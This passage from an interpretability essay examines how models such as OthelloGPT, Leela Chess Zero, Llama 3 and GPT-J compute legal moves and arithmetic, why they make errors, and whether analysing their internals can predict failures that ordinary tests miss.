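In the second step, OthelloGPT finds the legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if, in any of the eight directions, an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs leads from that square to one of the player's own discs. This short rule generates all the patterns on the researchers' list that can matter. Each pattern guarantees that the move is legal, so a neuron that detects one exactly is applying one case of the rules of Othello rather than making a rough guess. A set of neurons that covered every pattern would be a complete algorithm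 for this step.

The assignment of patterns to neurons can be arbitrary, just as a program can store its data in an arbitrary order. The gaps in coverage and the neurons that respond to the move number matter more, because a short statement of the rules would not predict them.

A short description of the first step is harder to find. Maar's flipping rules cover the same lines as the legal-move patterns, read from the other end, so one sentence can generate them too. The failed experiment is therefore also weak evidence against the idea that OthelloGPT carries out this short procedure with one group of neurons per rule. The 2024 researchers also reported that the A4 rule does not generalise to other board positions, so one sentence is unlikely to generate both this rule and its neighbours.

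Another reader explained why this step might have to be untidy. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned each disc beforehand, and that depends on all the earlier flips. An ordinary program updates the board after every move. OthelloGPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, and each layer can use only what previous layers have computed about earlier positions. By the time the finished board for the previous move is available, the model should already have finished the current one. It therefore has to work with partly completed boards, and rules that are usually right may be a good way to do that. This would explain why training produces heuristics here, but it would not make them an algorithm.

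The comparison with uniform circuits is also limited because OthelloGPT plays on only one size of board, so there is no family of circuits to generate, and any single circuit has a finite description. Whether the model's rules amount to an algorithm then depends on how much shorter their description is than a list of the model's parts, and there is no agreed threshold for this.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, come close to measuring this for the model's representation of the board. An ordinary set of probes uses 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. They replaced these with one vector for each square, one for each state, and a shared rule for combining them. Their version was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

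However, most of this saving does not require structure shared between squares. A probe that chooses among three states needs only two directions per square, because only the differences between the scores matter. That alone reduces the parameter count to 65,536. The further saving is about 14%, which is weak evidence for a compact description of the board. The probes also do not describe how the model computes the board state.

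### Coverage, reuse and level of description

By definition, an algorithm gives the right answer for every input in its domain. This test applies to the whole mechanism, since each check in the adder is irrelevant to most sums. OthelloGPT nearly passes this test on random games. Beckmann and Queloz point out that it also predicted legal moves in games that its developers had withheld from training, such as all those with one particular opening, which make up about a quarter of possible sequences.

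The Othello model is less reliable late in the game, whereas a program that applied the rules would be equally reliable throughout. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. The model's top choice can still be legal in these positions.

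Training data also affects whether the same architecture comes close to a general procedure or falls well short of one. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Keyon Vafa and co-workers on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. The model sometimes accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

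*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Training directly rewards information that helps predict the next move, so it does less to make a model distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. Such boards can have different legal moves later, and other researchers have found that OthelloGPT represents the board least reliably in these cases.

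One might also expect a general mechanism to use the same components in many different cases. For example, the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were also active in tables and citations. OthelloGPT has a few such components. Besides the attention heads that copy ownership, Maar found a neuron that seems to handle moves on F5, G6 and H7, which lie on one diagonal and can all enclose discs as far as C2. But the model uses other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

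Having separate rules for each square is only weak evidence against an algorithm. OthelloGPT's MLPs receive the whole board as a single vector, with different directions for different squares, so the model has no simple way to apply one check everywhere and has to learn a separate copy for each square. The binary adder also has separate checks for each column, and it is still an algorithm. Reuse is good evidence for a general procedure, but a lack of reuse can result from how a network receives its input.

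People can also disagree because they describe the same computation at different levels. A program that checks legal moves may consist of a few nested loops, but the processor that runs it performs a long series of small comparisons. Similarly, one researcher may say that OthelloGPT tracks a board while another describes its individual neurons, and both can be right. The disagreement over number circles in language models arises partly for this reason.

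A higher-level description still has to predict something, such as how a model's moves change when its representation of the board is edited. Lee and colleagues changed OthelloGPT's representation of one or more squares in 1,000 positions, and its predicted moves almost always matched the legal moves on the edited board. This supports the claim that OthelloGPT uses a board to choose moves, but not any particular account of how it builds one. Building the board and using it also overlap. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers gradually draw up the board while other computations are already using it.

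### A mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model's combination of general circuits and shallow shortcuts a "motley mix of mechanisms". The mechanisms run in parallel and jointly determine the answer. One of their examples is OthelloGPT, which has local rules, pattern detectors and move counters. They compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult each other.

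On this view, a model with a sound circuit can still give wrong answers, because other mechanisms can outweigh the circuit. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms, in which a model has to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. The researchers found a circuit that processed the logical form correctly. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible, because mechanisms that respond to the content interfered.

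They also argue that, although people use heuristics too, people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Good answers do not show whether a language model relies on such principles, so they conclude that models do not deserve the trust we give to minds that rely on them, even when some of the models' circuits are sound.

The mixed picture fits OthelloGPT well, since its pattern detectors are much closer to an exact procedure than its rule for A4 is. But parallel parts may not always count as separate mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz treat the five frequencies in the modular-addition network as an early glimpse of the mixture, although all five apply the same formula. Since one short description covers all five, the network is better described as running one algorithm with five parts.

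The same problem affects a more systematic test that they cite. Merullo and co-workers measured how much a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. The rise is larger for weights that matter for many inputs than for weights that matter for only a few. Removing the less broadly used weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory but left logical reasoning largely intact. This is good evidence that some components of a model are much more general than others. But the test can't identify heuristics by itself, because a rarely used part of an algorithm would also have a small effect on the average error. In the adder, for example, a check for a carry that crosses twenty columns matters in very few sums.

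### Are heuristics all there is?

The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes that all neural network computation consists of heuristics. It defines a heuristic broadly as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data, such as a logical test or a fact lookup. In this account, later layers use the outputs of earlier heuristics, and networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways. A network might also search or plan, but the essay predicts that heuristics would carry out the search.

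Under this definition, an algorithm can be made up of heuristics. Every check in the binary adder would be a heuristic, as would the neurons that rotate numbers in a modular-addition network. The essay acknowledges that one can break down almost anything into a large enough bag of heuristics, which makes some versions of the hypothesis impossible to disprove. Its testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces and how they combine, perhaps with help from AI. It also warns that researchers can find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so the published evidence probably overrepresents simple rules.

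Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied whether the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, looks ahead. Leela normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible moves, but they tested the network alone. They used puzzles in which the best line has at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

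If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the third. The researchers patched the network's activity on one square at a time, using activity from a slightly altered position. Patching the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had an effect equivalent to lowering it to about 37%. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

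One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In over 10% of puzzles, removing that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less.

Leela also reuses components more than OthelloGPT does. It treats each square as a separate token and applies the same weights to all of them, so one attention head can follow knight moves from anywhere on the board. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

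But the researchers selected positions where look-ahead was likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Leela might therefore have learned a stock of common combinations, a possibility the essay on heuristics also raises. The heads that follow piece moves from any square make a more general method plausible, but the experiments traced only the correct line of play, so they do not establish whether Leela compares it with alternatives, as a search algorithm would.

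## What differs inside the model when the answer is wrong

A sound mechanism that others outweigh is only one possible cause of a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers "226 − 68 =" with 148 instead of 158. The error could have at least four causes:

- The model lacks a rule that favours 158 over 148.
- It has such a rule, but the rule adds too little to the logit of 158.
- The rule works normally, but other components favour 148 more strongly and outvote it.
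- The rule would work, but it receives a blurred encoding of 226 or 68.

The answer depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the correct answer, 158, usually has a logit of 10 and 148 has a logit of 9. The model will output 148 instead if the logit for 158 falls to 8 or the logit for 148 rises to 11. To tell whether the rules supporting 158 were weaker than usual or those supporting 148 were stronger, researchers have to measure both logits and compare them with runs that succeeded.

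### Wrong answers do not lack heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors of Llama 3 8B. Either too few heuristics apply to some prompts, or enough apply but their neurons stay inactive or add little to the right answer. They took 50 prompts that the model answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong, then counted the neurons whose labels fit each prompt. The prompts it got wrong had more of these neurons on average.

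Next, they added up how much all the heuristic neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer. The average was only slightly higher for prompts the model answered correctly. They base their view that errors come mainly from weak support for the right answer on this difference.

Such a small difference barely helps tell right answers from wrong ones. With 50 prompts in each group, two averages must differ by about 0.4 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. Even with a difference of that size, if the values followed a normal distribution, a random prompt answered correctly would have more support than a random prompt answered incorrectly only about 61% of the time.

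The neuron count is also hard to interpret. For 226 − 68, it includes a neuron labeled "first operand is even" whether or not that neuron activates. A random sample of errors could also have more matching neurons simply because it contains more multiplications. Llama 3 8B makes more mistakes in multiplication than in addition, and labels are more common among its multiplication neurons. In a later study with the same labels, Naganna and colleagues could label all 733 multiplication neurons they examined but only 76% of the addition neurons.

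The test also does not measure support for the wrong answer. A prompt can have plenty of support for the correct answer, 158, and still fail because 148 has more, so the result does not show whether the rules favoring 158 were weak or were outweighed.

### The same calculation in three formats

Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The table shows accuracy on 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000:

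| Model | Symbols | Word problems | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

The smallest model solved at least 52% of these problems correctly when they were written in Python but got the same problems wrong when they were written in symbols. It evidently can multiply those numbers, but it might use separate mechanisms for the two formats.

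To check this, the researchers ranked the late MLP neurons by their effect on correct answers in each format and looked for neurons near the top of all three rankings. In Llama 3 8B, the rankings overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When they ablated all late MLP neurons except the shared ones, the model kept nearly full performance on addition and subtraction once the rankings included 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Ablating only the shared neurons did far more damage than ablating the same number of random ones.

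Rai and colleagues found somewhat weaker overlap when they varied addition questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In three of five pairs of variants, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In the remaining two pairs, only one variant's circuit worked on the other variant.

The shared neurons can respond differently in different formats. Among those that Naganna and colleagues could label, 54% of the addition neurons but only 20% of the multiplication neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats. A format could therefore cause errors by changing the activity of neurons that the model also uses in other formats.

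### What copied activity can repair

For the repair experiment, Naganna and colleagues chose calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one, and compared three versions:

- In the matched version, both runs had the same operands.
- In the mismatched version, the copied activity came from a calculation with different operands.
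- In the random version, the researchers copied the activity of equally many randomly chosen neurons.

In the matched version, copying activity from word problems or code into symbolic questions repaired over 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80–85% of multiplication errors. It also repaired about 90% of division errors when the activity came from word problems. With activity from code, division repairs were less consistent, and adding more neurons made them less successful. The random version repaired almost nothing, so a general disturbance cannot explain the results.

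The mismatched control would help show what the copied activity contains. Suppose a model fails on 52 + 27, and researchers copy in activity from a successful run on 31 + 16. If the activity carries the answer to 31 + 16, the model should give 47. If it only restores a state in which the neurons work properly, the model should give 79. Naganna and colleagues describe this control but discuss the outcome of only the random control.

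The matched activity probably encodes the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a probe first reads the answer with more than 50% accuracy at layer 19, and the copied neurons span layer 16 to the end of the network. About 79% of the labels on the shared addition neurons concern the result rather than the operands, so copying these neurons largely means copying activity that promotes the right answer.

The repair still shows that the rest of the network can turn the right neuron activity into the right output, but it doesn't explain why the activity was wrong. For example, attention might have delivered a poor encoding of the operands, which would be more likely in a long word problem. Researchers could test this by copying only the operand neurons, or only layers 16 to 18. The experiment also covers only calculations that the model solves in some format, so it excludes the problems where a missing rule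 is most plausible.

### Sound components that lose the vote

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) looked for mechanisms that are outweighed by others in a simpler task. They had seven models finish lines of code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. The models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so each question is a choice between four tokens.

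The researchers applied the logit lens to every attention head and to the MLP neurons most likely to affect these tokens. A component was right on a prompt if it gave the correct token the highest logit of the four. They interpreted a component as part of a sound mechanism if it was right at least 70% of the time for more than one number of brackets. One number would not be enough, because a head that always promotes four brackets is right on every four-bracket prompt without counting.

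All seven models were almost perfect with one or two brackets. The table shows how they did with three and four, and how many attention heads met the standard:

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets | Sound heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 of 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 of 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 of 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 of 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 2 of 1,024 |
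| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 7 of 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 4 of 1,024 |

One attention head in CodeLlama was right almost every time for all four numbers of brackets, which is better than the whole model. It attends mainly to the first function whose bracket is still open. Most other components were much less selective, and when they promoted the correct token, they usually promoted wrong ones too.

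For example, one neuron in CodeLlama has a value vector that ranks the single bracket near the bottom and both the triple and quadruple brackets near the top. The neuron promotes the single bracket when its activity is negative and the other two when it is positive. It therefore can't promote the quadruple bracket without also promoting the triple.

Rai and colleagues then strengthened the most reliable heads by multiplying their output by a number between 1.1 and 2. They used the same heads for every prompt, regardless of the number of brackets. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads, every model except GPT-2 Small reached about 100% on all four versions of the task.

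Amplifying the output of a model's own heads could hardly improve its answers this much if the model lacked the necessary information. The mechanism was present, but other components outweighed it. GPT-2 Small may be different, because strengthening its heads did not fix the four-bracket prompts. However, GPT-2 Medium has equally few heads that are accurate on those prompts, but the method worked there. Rai and colleagues could not explain the difference.

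The near-perfect scores exaggerate how general the repair is. Prompts that need the same number of brackets differ only in which number they contain, so the test effectively has four cases, and 150 successes on one case are little more evidence than one success. The researchers also tuned the multiplier on similar prompts. They acknowledge that synthetic data may have made the method look more effective than it is.

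They did not weaken the faulty components either. Strengthening a sound head would help equally whether its signal was too weak or the opposing signal was too strong.

Strengthening 30 attention heads brought smaller gains in arithmetic. Llama 3 8B improved from 82.3% to 84.3% on addition and from 74.1% to 80.1% on multiplication, removing about 11% and 23% of its errors. Pythia-6.9B improved more on multiplication, from 14.4% to 34.7%. GPT-2 XL got no additions right before or after, as one would expect if it had no mechanism to strengthen. The experiment changed only attention heads, though MLP neurons do most of the calculation in these models, so it may have missed cases where neurons promoting the right answer were outweighed by others.

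### Why GPT-J is often wrong by exactly 10

The size of an error can also suggest its cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's mistakes on sums of two numbers below 100. More than half of the mistakes were wrong numbers, and the rest were not numbers at all. Of the wrong numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

Losing a carry would make GPT-J's answer 10 too low, but an addition problem only has a carry if its units digits add up to 10 or more. Such problems were not significantly more common when the answer was 10 too low than when it was wrong by a different amount. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore rejected the carry explanation and looked at how GPT-J turns its encoding of the sum into logits.

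The final logits usually have a strong wave with a period of 10, so when the sum is 75, GPT-J also gives high scores to 65 and 85. The logits tend to fall as numbers get larger, so 65 tends to score higher than 85. This would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high. The researchers concluded that the errors come from reading out the sum.

This explains which wrong answers are likely, but not why GPT-J gets a particular prompt wrong, because the same wave is present when it answers correctly. The fault could also arise earlier, since an encoded sum that is imprecise in overall size would also cause errors of 10. Researchers could check this by reading the encoded sum at layer 18 on prompts that GPT-J gets wrong.

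In either case, the wrong answer keeps the correct last digit, so most of the mechanism seems to have worked. In multiplication, Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. A model with no relevant rule would be unlikely to come so close.

### Wave-like encodings and correct answers

If models encode numbers as waves, an irregular wave might cause an error. To study this, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built probes in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* and trained them to read the correct result from each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Each probe gives every number from 0 to 999 a score made up of sine waves, and training adjusts the waves' frequencies, heights and starting points.

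The probes predicted the correct result more accurately when the model answered correctly. In multiplication, a probe at some layer found the right product in 74% of the calculations the model got right, but in only 26% of those it got wrong. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the regularity of the waves may determine whether the model answers correctly.

But these probes would detect the correct result less well on failed prompts whatever the cause of the error. If the model calculates 84 instead of 96, its internal state could contain regular waves for 84, and a probe would still fail to read 96. To show that irregular waves cause errors, researchers would have to check whether failed runs clearly encode the wrong number or don't clearly encode any number.

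The 26% also suggests that the model sometimes has the right product internally and then outputs a different one. The corresponding figure was 57% for subtraction errors and 94% for division errors. The subtraction figure rests on few errors, since the model got 99.8% of subtractions right. The division figure may include lucky matches, because many quotients are small numbers and a match from a probe at any layer counts.

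Štefánik and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers in three models by moving the internal state towards an artificial pattern that the probe decodes as the right number. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Later layers can therefore use such a pattern, but the researchers had to know the right answer to choose it.

In another test, they removed whole layers after which the probes could often no longer read the correct result. Removing any one of three such layers reduced division errors by 27–64%, depending on the layer. For multiplication, only one of three removals helped, raising accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. Removing a layer does not give the model the answer, so an error that disappears without the layer suggests that the layer was interfering. However, the layer whose removal helped multiplication is early in the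 network, where the probes could read very few correct products even before the removal.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gives more direct evidence that poor input can cause errors. It attributes some arithmetic errors to number tokens whose starting vectors deviate from the model's usual wave pattern. Moving those vectors closer to the pattern improved accuracy.

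### Warning signs before the answer is known

A missing rule is the least likely cause of most arithmetic errors in Llama 3 8B. The model has matching neurons even for problems it gets wrong, and it can often solve the same problem in another format. In the bracket task, the evidence best supports competition between answers as the cause, while the work on number vectors shows that some arithmetic errors come from imprecise representations of the operands. These causes can also occur together, because an imprecise operand weakens every neuron that depends on it and so makes the model more likely to choose a competing answer.

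Most of the measurements behind these conclusions require knowing the right answer, so they cannot detect new errors without modification. Some related signs can be measured without knowing the right answer.

Poor input is the easiest to look for because the operands are in the prompt. A probe can read them from the internal state, and a program can compare the result with the prompt. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes that read input numbers with over 90% accuracy in most layers and models. But Llama 3 8B gets only about 3% of additions wrong, so a probe that misread even 5% of operands would raise more false alarms than there are errors. Checking the starting vectors is more practical because researchers can check each number once, before anyone asks a question.

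Competition may leave a small gap between the two highest logits, which a researcher can measure without knowing the right answer. A researcher can also check whether the model's output disagrees with a component that is more often right. For example, if the reliable head in CodeLlama favours four brackets and the model writes three, the model is probably wrong. Researchers need examples with known answers to find such a head, but they can then use it on new prompts without knowing the answers.

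If a model computes the right answer but loses it in later layers, a probe's reading might differ from the model's output. Checking for such mismatches would be a poor way to detect multiplication errors in Llama 3.2 3B. The probes failed to find the product at any layer in 26% of the calculations that the model got right, which is about 24% of all calculations. The model got fewer than 10% wrong, so even if the check flagged every error, over 70% of its flags would be false alarms.

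Comparing a model's answers across formats can reveal errors without access to its internals. If the model gives different answers to the same multiplication in symbols and in Python, at least one must be wrong. For Llama 3.2 1B, the answers would differ on more than half of the problems that Naganna and colleagues used.

A missing rule is the hardest cause of a wrong answer to detect in advance. If a model applies the same crude rule in every format, its components may agree, its logits may be far apart, and its encoding of the operands may be accurate, even when its answer is wrong.

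## Predicting failures that ordinary tests miss

A small gap between two logits can be a reason to doubt an answer after a model has given it, but someone deciding whether to rely on the model would rather know beforehand which questions it will get wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a model's internals might make such predictions possible, though it acknowledges that current methods still struggle to detect failures to generalise.

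### What counts as anticipating a failure

Explaining a known failure is much easier than predicting a new one, so the standard for prediction should be strict. An internal analysis counts as predicting a failure if it uses ordinary inputs, identifies a new class of inputs that the model will get wrong, and does so better than a study of the model's behaviour alone.

The last condition depends on the kind of behavioural test. A held-out test uses new inputs drawn in the same way as the training data. In a stress test, researchers build inputs to probe a likely weak spot. For example, they might give numbers of equal length to a program that may only be counting digits. An analysis that outperforms only the held-out test may have found something that a few harder questions would also have revealed.

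Most earlier results don't meet this standard. The one-digit lookahead rule predicted failures on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, but anyone who suspected trouble with carries would have tested those sums too. The progress measures for modular addition predicted a success rather than a failure, and researchers repaired failed runs only after seeing the failures.

### Attention patterns that reveal a rule

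Li and colleagues studied 270 models that accept or reject strings of brackets. The models agreed on ordinary strings but disagreed on badly nested ones like "))((". The researchers tried to predict which models would accept the badly nested strings, using only how each model processed ordinary ones.

A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In "())(()", this happens only at the third bracket. Each model classifies the string at a final end token, and attention from that token shows which positions the model draws on. The researchers looked for attention heads that separated the violating positions from the others in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Models with such a head usually rejected the badly nested strings. Knowing whether a model had one improved predictions of how it would handle these strings,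 even after the researchers accounted for its size and training settings.

They found a similar link in 79 small models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog that can swim will bark", a model has to move "will" to the front, although "can" comes first. All the models were perfect on ordinary sentences, where moving the first auxiliary verb also gives the right answer. An attention pattern on those sentences again helped to predict whether a model would move the correct verb or the first one when the two differed.

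Ablation showed that some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. In the question task, ablation did not change the models' behaviour on new sentences. A pattern can therefore be a reliable sign of a rule without helping to carry it out. In the bracket models, the effect of an ablation on ordinary strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on the new ones, so ablating a component on familiar inputs may not show what it will do on unfamiliar ones.

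The study meets the first condition and clearly beats a held-out test. But the researchers had built the training data around the disputed strings, so the analysis revealed which models would fail, not which inputs would cause failures. It also relied on comparing hundreds of models, whereas a company usually has one model to assess. A stress test with 1,000 strings showed directly which models would fail.

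Li and colleagues mention another case that fits the second condition better. Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way it would fail, and built a kind of visual illusion to test the prediction.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide the most direct test in a pretrained language model. They studied whether knowing how Llama 3 8B Instruct solves ordinary examples of a task helps to tell its right answers from its wrong ones when the prompts change. They used five tasks:

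- deciding whether a price lies between two others
- finding the name that occurs only once in a short story
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU
- pretending not to know the Harry Potter books, as instructed

The prompts for each task were changed in two ways, for ten shifts in all. For example, some prompts contained typos and others used a different language.

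Their main method, counterfactual simulation, is easiest to follow in the names task. Given "Mary and John were working at the school. John decided to give a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that models keep track of whether the name that occurs once came first or second. The method uses this as follows:

1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
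2. Find the directions in the residual stream that carry the position. With the right directions, copying in "second" from another prompt changes the answer above from Mary to John.
3. Run the model on a new prompt, such as one with Chinese names, and record its answer and its activity along those directions.
4. Copy that activity into many of the ordinary prompts. If the model chose the first name in the new prompt, it should now choose the first name in these prompts too.
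5. Use the share of prompts in which this happens as the score.

A high score suggests that the model reached its new answer by the usual mechanism, so the answer is probably right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it has to run the model many times for each question.

Value probing takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier on ordinary prompts to predict "first" or "second" from the same directions, then apply it to the new prompt. The score is the classifier's confidence in the more likely value. If the model's activity lies close to the boundary between the two values, the score is low and the answer is suspect.

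Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and with probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They measured success by AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

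### Where the method helped

Counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC-ROC on the shifted prompts by 13.84% over earlier methods and performed best on eight of the ten shifts. The table covers six of them and uses the better version of each method.

| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Model's confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
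| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Countries: different language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Exam questions: distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

The currency shift is a good example because the new symbol has no bearing on whether one number lies between two others. Suppose the model gets 90 of 1,000 such questions wrong. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that catches 80% of the errors would also flag about 230 right answers with counterfactual simulation and about 590 with the model's confidence. Even with counterfactual simulation, three quarters of the flagged answers would be right.

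Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers read the model's free-text answers. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 when a program first extracted the "yes" or "no", but only 0.624, slightly below confidence, when they compared the opening tokens directly. Value probing doesn't use the answer and scored 0.777, so the internal mechanism does seem to contain useful information.

Counterfactual simulation helped more when a shift caused a larger drop in the model's accuracy. In one version of the country task, the prompt began with two example cities from a single country. When that country was Vietnam, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. When it was Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored at most 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

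### Where it did not

On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence. The gain was small when the questions had a distracting fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". Huang and colleagues point out that MMLU mixes subjects such as international law and abstract algebra, which share little besides the multiple-choice format. They know how the model carries its chosen option to the output, but not how it chooses. A model that picks the wrong option can still carry that choice to the output in the normal way.

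The same problem would probably arise in arithmetic. Suppose a model adds 31 and 26 and gets 47 instead of 57. If researchers took the directions that carry the sum and copied them into other prompts, the model might reliably answer 47 there. The method would then give the wrong answer a high score, because it detects departures from a mechanism and can miss errors in the mechanism itself.

The method did best on tasks with a simple mechanism that other researchers had already described, often with one or two quantities to check. If a model instead relies on a bag of heuristics, so that its correct answers depend on different combinations of neurons for different inputs, there may be no usual mechanism to look for. It is unclear from these five tasks how well the method would work in that case.

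The study also doesn't meet the strict standard for anticipating a failure. The researchers had to run the model on the changed prompts, so the method flags individual answers and does not identify a class of risky inputs in advance. They chose the shifts because they had seen accuracy fall, so behavioural testing had already found the problem. The results therefore provide little evidence about how many false alarms the method would raise after a harmless change.

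### Mechanisms that change with the input

All such predictions assume that the mechanism a model uses on ordinary inputs is still relevant on new ones. Researchers usually trace a circuit using prompts of one form that the model answers correctly, and Barez and colleagues warn that the circuit may work differently or incompletely on other inputs. A monitor based on the circuit could then fail without visible signs.

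Rai and colleagues measured how often circuits carry over from one variant of a task to another. They used 32 variants of four tasks, with changes such as altering the number of people in a sentence or making an active sentence passive. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. The addition circuits carried over better than most.

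One proposed method sorts prompts by which connections matter for each one, then traces a separate circuit for every group. It separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

Longer numbers could cause a similar change of mechanism. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on addition with every combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. They used activation patching to measure how important each attention head was for each combination. The results fell into three groups: operands of equal length, sums with a one-digit operand, and all other combinations. The important heads were mostly in layers 14 to 17 for operands of equal length, but were spread through the network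 for the third group.

The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and I don't think it shows that Gemma changes its algorithm. They noticed the three groups in the model's accuracy before they analysed its internals. They also compared only attention heads, although MLPs do much of the arithmetic in other models. The distance in the prompt between digits in the same column depends on the lengths of the operands, so even a single procedure might need different heads to bring those digits together.

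*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes that a model is more likely to generalise if it uses much the same circuit across the subtasks of a task. In case studies that included arithmetic and Boolean expressions, this consistency predicted how well models handled longer inputs, new structures and new combinations. Researchers must choose which subtasks to compare, so the measure is more useful for checking a suspected weakness than for discovering one.

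### Explanations that fit only familiar data

An explanation can also go wrong when the mechanism stays the same, because researchers simplify a model to understand it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They reduced the vectors that determine attention in the second layer to a few dimensions and checked whether the simplified model made the same predictions as the original.

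On familiar bracket structures, a simplified model with as few as four dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time. It often disagreed on new structures, where the original still did almost perfectly, so anyone relying on it would have predicted failures that didn't happen. A different simplification, in which each position attends to only one other, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more than ten deep. The original got about 75% of those right, so relying on this simplification would have meant missing some real failures.

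Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar strings. The number helix in GPT-J may have the same problem, since Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to numbers below 100, and whatever it leaves out could matter more for larger numbers.

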